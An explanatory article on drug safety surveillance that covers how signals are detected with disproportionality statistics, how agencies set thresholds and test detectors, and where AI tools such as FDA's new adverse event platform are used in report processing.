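# AI in drug safety surveillance and the risks of acting on automated signals

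## What is a drug safety signal, and how does it lead to a public health decision?

Pharmacovigilance is the work of finding, assessing and understanding the harms of medicines and vaccines. After a product is approved, regulators, pharmaceutical companies and health agencies do much of this work by collecting reports of suspected side effects and searching them for patterns. A pattern becomes a safety signal when somebody judges that it deserves investigation, but a signal does not prove that the product causes harm.

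The international system for monitoring drug safety grew out of the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded by founding a Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which writes guidance for the field. Countries share their case reports through the programme.

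A case report describes a suspected side effect in one patient. It has fields for age, sex, suspect drug and outcome, and usually a free-text account of what happened. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describe how the agency's reviewers handle these reports in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* Reviewers check that each report is complete, look for duplicates, decide how urgent it is and weigh it together with similar cases. This takes a lot of labour, and the number and complexity of reports have risen for decades, so the field has turned to software and now to AI.

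### Why monitoring continues after approval

The trials behind a new drug typically enrol a few thousand people. If 3,000 of them take the drug and it seriously harms one user in 10,000, the chance that the trials record even one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. A single case would also be hard to distinguish from bad luck. Under the statistical "rule of three", if no case occurs among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Zero cases in 3,000 patients is therefore compatible with a harm that affects one user in 1,000, or 1,000 people if a million go on to take the drug.

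Some products still have few users after approval. US law once required a safety analysis after a drug had been on the market for 18 months and 10,000 people had used it, but FDA notes that many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users.

Length matters as well as size, because a trial that lasts a year cannot show a harm that takes five years to develop. In 2025, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), recommended that the product information for clozapine cover cancers of the blood. The antipsychotic had been in use for decades. Trials also tend to enrol few pregnant women, very old people or patients with several diseases. For example, EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) describes how PRAC examined reports of elderly people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live vaccine against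 chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The European Commission then triggered a referral, which is a formal EU review of a product.

### Spontaneous reports and health records

Most signals after approval still come from spontaneous reporting, in which patients and clinicians voluntarily report events and companies must pass on the reports they receive. Its great strength is that anyone can report any event with any product, including events no researcher had thought to study.

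These reports lack a denominator, meaning a count of the people who took the product. Suppose there are 40 reports of liver failure for each of two drugs, one taken by two million people and the other by 20,000. Even if every case had been reported, the risk would differ a hundredfold despite the identical counts. The numerator is also unreliable, because many harms go unreported and publicity can sharply increase reporting without any rise in harm. Nobody can calculate a risk from such data alone, or rank two drugs by their totals. Nor does a report establish the cause of an event. The patient's illness or another medicine may be responsible, as EMA's *Signal management* page points out.

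The databases are very large all the same:

- VigiBase is the WHO programme's global database. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The global medicines safety database* puts it at more than 40 million reports in February 2025, and *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (2025), in a later revision, at 44 million in January 2026.
- EudraVigilance is the EU's database. At the end of 2025, by EMA's count, it held 31,253,245 reports about 17,898,709 individual cases. The totals differ because one patient's case can have an initial report and several follow-ups. About 2.2 million of the reports came from clinical trials.
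- FDA's figure is a yearly flow: about 6 million reports across seven databases, for products ranging from drugs and vaccines to cosmetics and animal food. FDA gave it in March 2026 when it launched a single platform to replace them.

These totals overlap, since regulators pass reports on to one another and to WHO.

The other main kind of data is routine health records, which consist of insurance claims and the electronic records that doctors and hospitals keep during care. These records do provide a denominator, because an analyst can count everyone in them who received a drug. The analyst can then see how many later had the event and compare that rate with the rate among similar patients on another treatment.

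Records have their own gaps. They show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, not that the patient took it, and they often miss what people buy without a prescription. An event enters the data only if the patient sought care and somebody coded it correctly. People who receive a drug also differ from people who do not, often because they are sicker, and that difference alone can be mistaken for a side effect. For a very rare event or a newly marketed drug, even a large set of records may hold too few cases to support a conclusion.

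Reports are good for identifying possible safety problems, while records are better for testing them. Europe has not finished combining the two. EMA writes that its joint working group with national regulators unanimously made using such records in signal management a priority for the future.

### From a case report to a decision

Pelorine is a fictional migraine tablet with a single licence for the whole EU. A doctor in Lyon admits a 44-year-old woman with a kidney stone, seven weeks after she started taking Pelorine. The leaflet does not mention kidney stones. The doctor reports the case to the French medicines agency, which sends the report to EudraVigilance. A copy also goes to VigiBase. If the doctor had told the manufacturer instead, the company would have had 15 days to submit the report to EudraVigilance.

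Nine months later, EudraVigilance holds 400 reports about pelorine, and 12 of them mention kidney stones. Kidney stones appear in 0.4% of reports in the rest of the database, so 400 reports would be expected to contain one or two. An algorithm makes this comparison, and the pairing of pelorine with kidney stones crosses its threshold. The pair then appears in a reaction monitoring report, a set of statistics that EMA produces for each substance every one, three or six months. (In 2025, EMA generated 14,555 of these reports for 2,799 substances.) The pair is now a statistical flag, but nobody has yet read the 12 cases together.

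EMA keeps a list of designated medical events, which are serious conditions that medicines often cause. Regulators give reports of these events special attention regardless of the statistical results.

The next step is triage, in which a reviewer at EMA checks whether the event is serious, whether the leaflet already covers it, and whether any reports are duplicates or have another possible explanation. Two of the 12 reports describe the same woman, one written by her doctor and one by her. Three other patients were also taking topiramate, an older migraine drug known to cause kidney stones. Of the remaining eight patients, six had the stone within three months of their first tablet, and one had a second stone after restarting.

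Validation is the judgement that such evidence justifies further analysis. EMA's staff decide that it does and enter pelorine in the EU's tracking system. The PRAC rapporteur, the committee member who leads on this drug, then confirms the signal. About 3% of the candidates that EMA reviewed in 2025 went on to PRAC. The pelorine evidence now meets the definition of a signal in EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), which covers a possible new causal link, or a new aspect of a known one, that is likely enough "to justify verificatory action".

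PRAC sets the timetable according to how much the signal could matter for public health. It asks the manufacturer for its trial data and a review of every case the company knows of. According to EMA, companies usually have two months to respond and PRAC then takes 60 days to assess the response, though either period can vary. Meanwhile, a study of insurance records finds 30 kidney stones a year per 10,000 patients on pelorine, and 14 on a comparable drug. If the comparison is fair, pelorine causes about 16 extra stones a year per 10,000 users. The reports could not have provided this figure, which is the first that a doctor could weigh against the drug's relief of migraine.

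PRAC recommends adding kidney stones to the product information. Because the licence covers the whole EU, the recommendation goes to EMA's main committee on human medicines for endorsement, and the company then makes the change.

Manufacturers also look for signals themselves. Since August 2025, every company with a product on the European market has had to monitor EudraVigilance as an additional source. Each company validates what it finds, follows its own procedure and applies to change the product information if the evidence warrants it. Companies no longer send each validated signal to the authorities as a separate notice, although they must still report an emerging safety issue in writing. According to EMA, regulators received 61 of these separate notices in a pilot between February 2018 and December 2025, considered 13 valid and confirmed one.

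In the United States, a single agency, the FDA, does the regulator's part. Staff in its drug and biologics centres screen the reports, enter potential signals in a tracking system, evaluate them and decide what to do.

Uppsala Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit foundation, runs the WHO programme under an agreement between Sweden and WHO, and supports more than 180 member countries and regions. It can spot patterns in the pooled data that a single country might miss, such as three unusual cases in each of ten countries. The centre alerts regulators to what it finds, but the regulators decide whether to change a label or withdraw a licence.

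The possible actions, from lightest to heaviest, are broadly these:

- no change beyond routine monitoring
- a demand for more evidence, such as further company data or a new safety study
- a change to the product information (the "label" in the US), which may be one more line in the list of side effects or a prominent warning
- a letter to health professionals, educational material or, in the US, a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, which is a safety programme that FDA can require for a particular drug
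- urgent restrictions on use, or an EU referral
- suspension or withdrawal from the market

In Europe, safety signals most often lead to a change in the product information. EMA reports that PRAC assessed 60 signals in 2025. Of these, 26 led to such a change, 12 needed only routine monitoring, one went to referral and 21 were still open at the end of the year. The 26 ranged from eyelash growth with afatinib, a cancer drug, to circulatory shock with the antibiotic co-trimoxazole.

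### Flags, signals, risks and alerts

Four terms in this field are easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | In the pelorine example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical flag | A drug and event pair that crosses an algorithm's threshold and that nobody has yet assessed | Twelve reports of kidney stones against an expected one or two |
| Signal | Information that somebody has judged to deserve investigation | The eight remaining patients, once EMA has validated the evidence |
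| Established risk | A harm that regulators accept the product can cause | Kidney stones in the product information |
| Clinical alert | An automated message to a clinician about a particular patient | A warning on screen when a doctor prescribes pelorine to a man who has had kidney stones |

A newspaper that presents a flag as an established risk may frighten patients off a drug they need. A hospital that programs an unresolved signal into its prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about a risk that regulators have not confirmed. Inconsistent official terms make these mistakes easier. EMA uses "potential signals" for drug and event pairs that it mostly closes without validating, while FDA uses the same phrase for concerns that it has already identified and is evaluating.

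FDA publishes those concerns in a quarterly report under a 2007 law. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the page that hosts the reports, explains that a listing means FDA has identified a potential signal and is evaluating it. It does not mean that FDA has found a causal relationship or concluded that the drug has the risk. FDA is also not advising clinicians on whether to prescribe the drug or patients on whether to stop taking it.

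FDA's *January - March 2026* report had 20 entries. By 4 June 2026, FDA had closed two without action and was still evaluating the other 18. Beyfortus, an antibody that protects infants against a respiratory virus, appeared twice. FDA had decided that the entry for seizures needed no action "at the time based on available information", which leaves room for FDA to return to the question. The entry for immune thrombocytopenia, a shortage of blood platelets, remained open. A drug missing from the newest report may still be under evaluation, because FDA posts each signal only in the quarter in which it first identifies it.

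Three measures describe how well a method separates real harms from harmless pairs. Suppose a method screens 1,000 drug and event pairs, of which 20 are real harms and 980 are harmless. Sensitivity is the share of real harms that the method flags, so if it flags 16 of the 20, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless pairs that it leaves unflagged, so if it leaves 882 of the 980 unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged pairs that are real harms. The method flagged 16 real harms and 98 harmless pairs, so its positive predictive value is 16 out of 114, or 14%.

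## How do algorithms find signals in reports of suspected side effects?

Kidney stones made up 3% of reports for pelorine, the fictional migraine tablet, and 0.4% of reports elsewhere in the database, a ratio of 7.5. This is called disproportionality, which means that an event is reported with a product more often than expected from the rest of the database. The standard measures of disproportionality all use the same four counts and differ mostly in how they handle small numbers.

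### The two-by-two table

To screen one drug and one event, an analyst sorts every report in the database into four cells.

| | With the event | Without the event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | a | b | a + b |
| Without the drug | c | d | c + d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which FDA describes as the foundation of many of these methods, divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

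PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. Among the drug's reports, the odds of the event are a to b. Among the others they are c to d:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d)

When the event is rare, b is almost as large as a + b, and the two ratios nearly agree.

The information component (IC) starts from an expected count. If the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other, the chance that a report mentions both would be the chance that it mentions the drug times the chance that it mentions the event. Multiplying by the total number of reports, N, gives the expected count E. The information component then compares E with the observed count O, which is simply a:

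E = (a + b)(a + c)/N

IC = log2[(O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)]

An information component (IC) of 0 means that the database holds as many reports pairing the drug with the suspected side effect as expected, and each increase of 1 means that the ratio of observed to expected reports doubles. The 0.5 that the formula adds to both the observed and expected counts has little effect when those counts are large.

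In a hypothetical database of 1,000,000 reports, the drug appears in 1,000, the event in 10,000 and both together in 20. So a = 20, b = 980, c = 9,980 and d = 989,020.

- PRR = (20/1,000) / (9,980/999,000) = 2.00
- ROR = (20/980) / (9,980/989,020) = 2.02
- E = 1,000 × 10,000/1,000,000 = 10
- IC = log2(20.5/10.5) = 0.97

The event is reported with this drug about twice as often as expected. Analysts put an interval around the estimate to see how far chance could explain that. The usual 95% interval for the reporting odds ratio is exp[ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]. The smallest cell accounts for nearly all of the sum, since 1/20 is 0.05 and the other three terms together add about 0.001. The interval here is 1.30 to 3.15. For the information component, *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* (2026) gives an approximate lower bound of IC − 3.3(O + 0.5)^(−1/2)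 − 2(O + 0.5)^(−3/2), which is about 0.21 here. Both lower bounds are just above the values that would mean no disproportion.

The measures agree this well only because the drug and the event each account for a small share of a large database. *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*, from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gives an example with only 100 reports, of which 20 concern paracetamol, 10 concern rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) and 8 concern both. The expected count is 2, so the observed count is four times the expected count, but the PRR is 16 and the ROR is 26. The expected count is inflated because it is calculated from all the reports, including the paracetamol reports that supply most of the rhabdomyolysis cases. The PRR and ROR leave paracetamol reports out of the comparison group.

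### Why shrinkage restrains small counts

Suppose another drug has only 10 reports in the large database, one of which mentions the event. The expected count is 0.1, so the raw ratio of observed to expected is 10, which looks far more alarming than the first drug's ratio of 2. But if 1% of reports mention the event regardless of the drug, a harmless drug with 10 reports has a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of having at least one that mentions it. A database with thousands of rarely reported drugs will contain many such ratios.

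A confidence interval alone does not solve the problem. The ROR for this single report is 11.0, and the usual formula gives a lower bound of 1.39, which is higher than the 1.30 for the drug with 20 reports. The formula is an approximation that works badly when a cell holds one report. An agency that flagged every drug with a lower bound above 1 would flag both, and ranking them by that bound would put the drug with one report first.

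Shrinkage pulls an unreliable ratio towards 1. Adding 0.5 to the observed and expected counts turns the raw ratio of 10 into 1.5/0.6 = 2.5. The IC is therefore 1.32, and its lower 95% bound is about −2.5, far below zero. On this evidence, the true reporting ratio could be 10 or a fifth of that expected for a harmless drug.

The shrunk ratio is a weighted average of the raw ratio and 1, in which the raw ratio has a weight of E/(E + 0.5) and E is the expected count. With an expected count of 10, that weight is 95%, and a raw ratio of 2.00 shrinks to 1.95. With an expected count of 0.1, the raw ratio has a weight of only 17%, and 1 has the other 83%.

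The 0.5 is a fixed choice. The gamma-Poisson shrinker, an empirical Bayes method that FDA and MHRA use, instead estimates from the database how strongly to pull. It works like this:

1. For each drug and event pair, the count n follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE. Here λ is the pair's true reporting ratio, which nobody can observe directly.
2. Across all pairs, λ follows a mixture of two gamma distributions, w × Gamma(α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × Gamma(α₂, β₂). Two components allow for a large group of unremarkable pairs and a smaller group with high ratios.
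3. The software chooses the five unknowns (w, α₁, β₁, α₂ and β₂) that best fit the counts in the whole database. This step is what makes the method "empirical".
4. Bayes' rule then updates the mixture for each pair. Each Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α + n, β + E), and the component that better predicted the count gains weight.
5. The score is the geometric mean of the updated distribution, exp(E[ln λ | n]), where E[ ] here denotes an average. Analysts call it the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). Its 5th percentile, EB05, serves as a cautious lower bound.

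With a single gamma distribution whose parameters are both 0.5, the updated mean is (n + 0.5)/(E + 0.5). The information component uses the same ratio, so the two methods are closely related.

An FDA plot shows how much the adjusted score, EBGM, shrinks raw ratios that are based on few reports. A single report with a raw ratio of 10,000, which is possible when both drug and event are very rare, gets an EBGM close to 1. Scores above 5 first appear at a raw ratio of about 10,000 for drug-event pairs with two reports, about 100 for pairs with ten, and about 10 for pairs with twenty. This gives FDA fewer false flags, but the first two or three reports of a real and very rare harm will probably not raise a flag. That is a good reason to have people read reports of the most serious events regardless of score, as EMA does with its designated medical events.

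The shrinkage method has found real problems. The first vaccine signal that FDA detected with it alone was fever-related seizures in young children after the 2010–11 version of Fluzone, an influenza vaccine. FDA had set its threshold and database restrictions in advance, so it could not adjust them to fit the result.

### The thresholds that agencies use

Agencies draw the line for a statistical flag in different places.

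- EMA calculates the ROR separately in five regions of the world. According to Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non‑Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*, it flags a pair if in at least one region the lower 95% bound is above 1 and there are at least five cases, or three for drugs under additional monitoring. The event must also be on a list of medically important events. In an earlier validation study, EMA used the PRR, with a lower bound above 1 and at least three reports.
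- MHRA requires an EBGM of at least 2.5, an EB05 of at least 1.8 and at least three reports. This applies to serious events reported in the UK with established medicines.
- FDA staff have worked with an EB05 above 2.
- Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses the method from which the information component comes. Published studies commonly require a lower 95% bound above 0, and the atropine study also asks for at least three reports.

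The drug with 20 reports shows how much this matters. If all the reports came from one region and the event was on EMA's list, the lower bound of 1.30 would raise a flag at EMA. MHRA would not flag it, because the raw ratio of 2.0 is already short of 2.5. Nor would FDA, since a score centred near 2 cannot have a lower bound above 2. (FDA's version can also adjust the expected count for differences between groups of patients, which might shift the score a little.)

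EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states that a very low threshold produces more flags than reviewers can handle, most of them false, leaving less time for the real ones, while a very high threshold delays or prevents the discovery of a harm. The guideline adds that the threshold affects performance much more than the choice of measure, because different measures perform about equally well once an agency sets a suitable threshold for each.

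In EudraVigilance, the rule raised 46,309 flags with a minimum of three cases, of which 4,577 matched reactions already listed in the product information, according to the supplement to Candore and colleagues' paper. With a minimum of five, it raised 30,483 flags, of which 4,143 matched. The higher minimum gave reviewers 15,392 fewer flags that matched no listed reaction, but it also missed 434 that matched one.

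If an agency has too many flags, EMA recommends raising the minimum number of reports and leaving the threshold for the disproportionality score's lower bound at 1. These scores correlate with the relative risks found in epidemiological studies, so a higher threshold for the lower bound tends to discard harms that raise the risk only modestly. These harms can still matter, because a 40% increase in heart attacks can hurt more people than a tenfold increase in a very rare skin disease. MHRA and FDA accept the loss of such signals in their statistical filters, though MHRA partly makes up for it by also picking out fatal reports, reports about children and reports that include terms on an alert list.

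Academic papers often require a signal to pass several thresholds at once. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* (2026) calls a signal "high-confidence" if it passes tests on the ROR, the PRR, the IC and the EBGM. But all four scores are calculated from the same four counts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The study also checks its results against VigiAccess, the public interface to VigiBase, but VigiBase contains many of the same American reports. It correctly warns that the sizes of the four scores are not comparable, so an ROR of 3 does not mean the same thing as an EBGM of 3.

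### Why the scores measure reporting and not risk

All four cells of the table count reports, and the table doesn't include how many people took the drug, so FDA warns against interpreting such an association as causal or as related to risk.

Suppose that half of the first drug's 1,000 reports describe nausea, and that doctors then stop reporting nausea because everyone knows about it. The drug now has 500 reports, of which 20 still mention the event. The expected count falls to about 5 and the ratio rises from 2 to 4, even though no patient is worse off. Publicity about the event could also raise the ratio by prompting more people to report it. Many reports about another product could hide a real disproportion, which is called masking.

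The score also depends on the comparison group. Vaccines mostly go to healthy people, and many reports about them describe typical reactions such as sore arms and fever. MHRA therefore calculates disproportionality for vaccines separately. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, it ran one calculation against vaccines only and another against vaccines and medicines combined. EMA's guideline reports that in a large international database, analysing subgroups separately, by age or region for example, finds more real harms with fewer false flags than analysing all the reports together. In a small database, the subgroups may contain too few cases for this to help.

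The correlation with relative risk that EMA cites is compatible with FDA's warning. Higher scores tend to go with higher risks across many pairs, but the score for any one pair may reflect a newspaper story rather than a higher risk. No calculation on the four counts can distinguish between these causes.

### How researchers test the methods

To test a detector, researchers need a reference set, which is a list of drug and event pairs whose true status they believe they know. It contains positive controls, which are established harms, and negative controls, which are pairs with no good evidence of a link.

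One of the most cited reference sets comes from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), an American research project. It has 165 positive and 234 negative controls, but covers only four outcomes: acute liver injury, acute kidney injury, heart attack and bleeding in the upper gut. Other sets take every reaction from product labels and are far larger. For example, SIDER 4.1 has about 140,000 drug-reaction pairs, although its last update was in 2015. These sets have no negative controls, so testers have to treat every unlisted pair as harmless and count real harms not yet recognised as false alarms.

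Candore and colleagues tested EMA's rule against a set of known reactions drawn from drug labels by PROTECT, a European research project. With the five-case minimum, the rule flagged 11.2% of the known reactions, and 13.6% of its flags matched a known reaction. The first figure is low mostly because an algorithm can't find reactions that nobody has reported. According to the supplement, only 7,256 of the 37,154 reactions in the set had ever appeared in a spontaneous report to EudraVigilance, and the rule flagged 57% of those.

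Many of the listed reactions were found in trials before approval, so regulators did not need spontaneous reports to find them. Limiting the list to reactions identified or confirmed after approval raised sensitivity to 25.7% but lowered positive predictive value to 4.2%. The measured performance of the same algorithm on the same database therefore depends on the list used to test it. EMA's guideline recommends using such figures only to compare methods within one database at one point in time.

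The study mainly examined what happened when EMA began to require reports of non-serious reactions as well as serious ones. The extra reports increased the number of flags by 5.5%. The researchers then replaced them with an equal number of scrambled reports, which kept each drug and each event as common as before but paired them at random. Flags still rose by 4.4%, so most of the increase seems to come from the larger number of reports.

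### Why the date of discovery matters

Once pelorine's leaflet lists kidney stones as a side effect, doctors look out for them and patients recognise them, so reports may climb steeply. A researcher who tests an algorithm on all of today's reports therefore gives it credit for finding a harm that was already listed in the leaflet. A fair test uses only the reports that existed before regulators recognised the harm.

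Groat and Karpow, two FDA staff members, show how much a test's result can depend on whether it accounts for dates. They took 23 problems with medication errors, such as mix-ups between similar packages, that FDA reviewers had already identified from reports. The shrinker's EB05 reached the threshold of 2 for 16 of them (70%), but for only 12 (52%) by the quarter in which reviewers logged the problem. It flagged the other four later, including needlestick injuries with the blood thinner enoxaparin, which reviewers logged at the end of 2018 and the algorithm flagged two years afterwards. The sample is small and covers errors in use rather than side effects. The researchers also did not count false flags, so their results can't be used to estimate positive predictive value.

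Most reference sets don't record when each reaction was officially recognised. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026) set out to supply these dates for the EU in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*. The European Commission archives every version of the official product information for centrally authorised medicines, which have a single licence for the whole EU. The first version that lists a reaction therefore shows when it was officially recognised.

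The researchers downloaded 17,763 versions of the product information for 1,513 medicines, from October 1995 to December 2025. They extracted section 4.8, "Undesirable effects", from each version and gave the text to DeepSeek V3, a large language model, which listed the reactions it found. Software then looked for each reaction in MedDRA, the standard dictionary regulators use to code events, and found exact matches for 73.5% of terms. For the others, the model first predicted which one to three of MedDRA's 27 organ classes were most likely, then picked the closest term within them. This matched another 22.2%.

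The full database has 125,026 drug-reaction pairs. The version meant for testing covers only medicines still on the market and has 110,823 pairs for 1,479 products. Of these pairs, 28,289 (25.5%) were added to the product information after approval, and the rest were there from the start. The median product lists 48 reactions. Half of all products had their first change within about two years of approval, and additions peaked in 2012, the year the EU set up PRAC. Cancer drugs and drugs that act on the immune system account for more than 40% of the pairs, so a detector's average performance over the whole set would depend heavily on how well it handles those drugs.

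Two researchers checked the extracted reactions by hand against the source and found 95.1% accuracy. Most of the errors were reactions the model had missed, which the researchers then added. This check is more thorough than many automated datasets get, but the paper describes it only for the latest version of each document, and the dates depend on older versions. If the model missed a reaction in the 2010 text but extracted it from the 2011 text, the dataset would date the reaction to 2011. Nobody has published an error rate for the dates.

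The dates are also late, because Kefala and colleagues record when a change to the product information became official, and regulators may have begun to investigate months earlier. A strict test would use only data from before the investigation began. The set also leaves out medicines with only national licences, which make up a large part of what Europeans take.

A harder problem is circularity. The researchers argue that their set is independent of spontaneous reports because it comes from regulatory decisions, but those decisions often begin with a flag in EudraVigilance. Harms that the ROR detects well have therefore had a better chance of reaching the label, and harms that it misses may be absent for that reason. The set will tend to favour the method already in use. This is only a prediction, because the paper presents the dataset without testing any detector on it.

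### Machine-learning detectors

Disproportionality analysis uses only four counts from the reports. A machine-learning detector can use much more, such as the time between the first dose and the event, the patient's other drugs, the words in the free text, or the effects of chemically similar drugs. Researchers train it on drug-event pairs from a reference set, and it learns which combinations of features distinguish harmful pairs from harmless ones. Some hybrid designs include a disproportionality score among the features. CIOMS's report on AI describes a more modest use, in which a decision tree helps dismiss false positives after the statistics have flagged them.

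Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance: a narrative review* that hybrids improve both sensitivity and specificity and that developers are increasingly adopting them, but they conclude that the practical use of AI in the field remains mostly confined to academic research. Their discussion of signal detection gives no scores comparing the new detectors with disproportionality on the same data. Some of the strongest results in the review are for other tasks. For example, an accuracy of 88% comes from a model that predicted which older hospital patients would have a drug reaction, not one that detected new harms in a database.

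It is plausible that these detectors help, since the reports do contain extra information. But tests on the available data can overstate their performance in several ways.

- If researchers split pairs at random, the same drug can appear in both training and test data. The detector may then do well because it has learnt that this drug causes many reactions.
- Without dates, the detector can learn from reports that people filed after a warning. The more features it reads, the more traces of the warning it can find, such as a narrative that mentions the new leaflet.
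- Negative controls can be too easy. One Japanese reference set, which Kefala and colleagues list among the older ones, took its 386 negative controls from Japan's own database of reports. A detector that someone tests on that database may partly be rediscovering how the set's makers chose the negatives.
- Reference sets contain far more real harms than live screening does. A method with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 85% on the OMOP set, where 41% of pairs are harms, against 14% in the earlier example, where 2% were.

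The second and fourth of these also make disproportionality look better than it is, but it is a formula with no training, so it cannot memorise a drug. A fairer comparison would train the detector only on harms that regulators recognised before a given date and test it on drugs that were not in its training data. Both methods would use only reports received before each harm was recognised, and both would be allowed to raise the same number of flags. The European dataset makes much of this possible, if someone adds credible negative controls and checks the dates.

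## Where is AI used in drug safety surveillance today?

Most of the AI now used in drug safety handles reports before anyone searches them for signals. It turns scanned forms into database entries, assigns codes and looks for duplicates. In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, the centre's head of research, Niklas Norén, says that developers concentrated on signal detection fifteen to twenty years ago. He says interest is now moving to case processing, which is expensive, labour-intensive and may bore the people who do it.

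Whether a tool counts as AI depends partly on the definition. Norén would not call disproportionality analysis AI in itself, but he does count a system that uses the resulting scores to steer assessors towards particular groups of cases. By that definition, safety agencies were using simple AI long before ChatGPT. Under an executive order, FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the new name does not mean the tools are more capable.

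The harm a tool's mistakes can do depends on its role. A tool that recommends gives answers that a person accepts or rejects one by one. A tool that ranks only puts the work in order. A tool that decides produces output that takes effect without anyone approving it.

| Stage | Tool | Status | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and coding | A vendor's "agentic" system at FDA | Live since April 2026, by the vendor's account | Extracts and codes; human check not described |
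| Redaction | Part of FDA's new platform | Platform launched in March 2026 | Not described |
| Coding of medicines | Uppsala's Koda | Existing tool | Decides, but can pass hard cases to a person |
| Duplicate detection | Uppsala's vigiMatch | In use | Identifies likely duplicates automatically |
| Duplicate detection | FDA's deduplication algorithm | Being implemented in 2024 | Identifies duplicates; human check not described |
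| Triage | FDA's InfoViP | Launched in 2022 | Ranks and organises reports for reviewers |
| Signal detection | Uppsala's vigiRank | Existing tool | Ranks |
| Signal detection | EMA's new AI functions | Planned for the second quarter of 2026; release unconfirmed | Not described |
| Signal detection | US health department's vaccine tool | In development since December 2023 | Would recommend hypotheses |

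### FDA's new platform

FDA's single platform for reports, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), went live on 11 March 2026. According to FDA, the first four of the seven databases it replaces were:

- FAERS, for drugs, biologics, cosmetics and colour additives
- VAERS, for vaccines, which FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and whose data it now displays in AEMS
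- two databases called AERS, one for animal drugs and one for animal food

Three more were due to follow by the end of May: MAUDE for medical devices, HFCS for human food and dietary supplements, and CTPAE for e-cigarettes and other tobacco products. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing from that month, still listed them as scheduled. The platform also takes consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions.

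The old databases cost about $37 million a year to run. FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years, which would cut the annual cost to roughly $13 million. FDA also now publishes reports in real time instead of once a quarter, which matters more to people outside the agency.

FDA's launch announcement mentions AI only in the job title of its Chief AI Officer. On a separate page, FDA lists "AI-based redaction and digitization tools" among the platform's features. Fox News' *FDA launches new AI-powered system to track drug and vaccine side effects* adds that AI will assist with manual data entry and event coding.

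Redaction matters more now that publication is immediate. FDA must not release information that identifies a patient, and it cannot reliably withdraw a name once it is online. It is unclear from FDA's description whether its software only recommends redactions for an employee to approve, or makes them itself and sends the report straight to the public site.

### The agentic system at intake

On 16 April 2026, the software company ThinkTrends (2026) announced that its agentic AI had gone live in the new platform. "Agentic" usually means that the software carries out a task in several steps without waiting for instructions at each one. One version of the announcement named the customer only as "the U.S. Federal Health Agency", while another named FDA.

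ThinkTrends says its system takes in emailed forms, scanned PDFs and handwritten reports, then extracts and standardises the data, classifies and codes each report, and converts everything into the structured format that FDA's analysts use. These are all intake tasks, and the company does not claim that the system detects signals or judges whether a drug caused an event.

The company also doesn't give an error rate or explain who checks the output. FDA's mention of digitisation tools is consistent with the company's claim but doesn't address either point. *ThinkTrends' Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA, Processing Adverse Event Reports* (Deswal, 2026) describes the system as part of a wider FDA programme that also uses agentic AI for product reviews and inspections.

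When FDA staff later screen the database for signals, they don't necessarily compare each code with the original report. Suppose five patients have the same rare reaction and the software files two of them under a vaguer term. A search for the precise term then finds only three cases, and the shrinkage applied to small counts lowers the score further. The reviewer may never see a flag that would prompt anyone to open the original reports.

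Some useful tools at this stage are simple. In FDA's *Natural Language Processing Oct 2025 Webinar* (2025), staff reported that the patient's age was missing from 22% of drug reports in 2002 and 44% in 2018, which makes harms to children harder to find. One of their projects uses a set of rules to recover the age from the report's text.

### The argument over public counts

FDA justifies the platform by saying that the old systems were fragmented and hard to search, which made important data difficult to reach and left blind spots. It concedes that the reports have limitations but argues that they can reveal clusters of events that point to unknown risks. With immediate publication, an outside researcher might notice such a cluster up to three months sooner. FDA also expects fewer freedom-of-information requests. The data seem to be in demand. FDA sources told Fox News that a pilot begun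 in September 2025 brought a 3,000% increase in users, although the article doesn't include the starting number.

A commentary in The Scientist accepts the dashboard's aim but criticises its execution. The dashboard shows how many reports mention a drug but not how many people took it. It also doesn't calculate disproportionality, and anyone who downloads the data to calculate it must first remove duplicate reports. The commentary also cites an expert estimate that only about 10% of adverse events are reported.

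FDA publishes disclaimers and an FAQ page. But VAERS carried similar warnings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and anti-vaccine groups still cited its raw death counts as proof that vaccines were killing thousands of people. In a national survey in August 2022, only about one in four US adults understood that a death reported after vaccination may have nothing to do with the vaccine. This is fairly strong evidence that a disclaimer on a separate page is not enough to stop people from misreading the reports.

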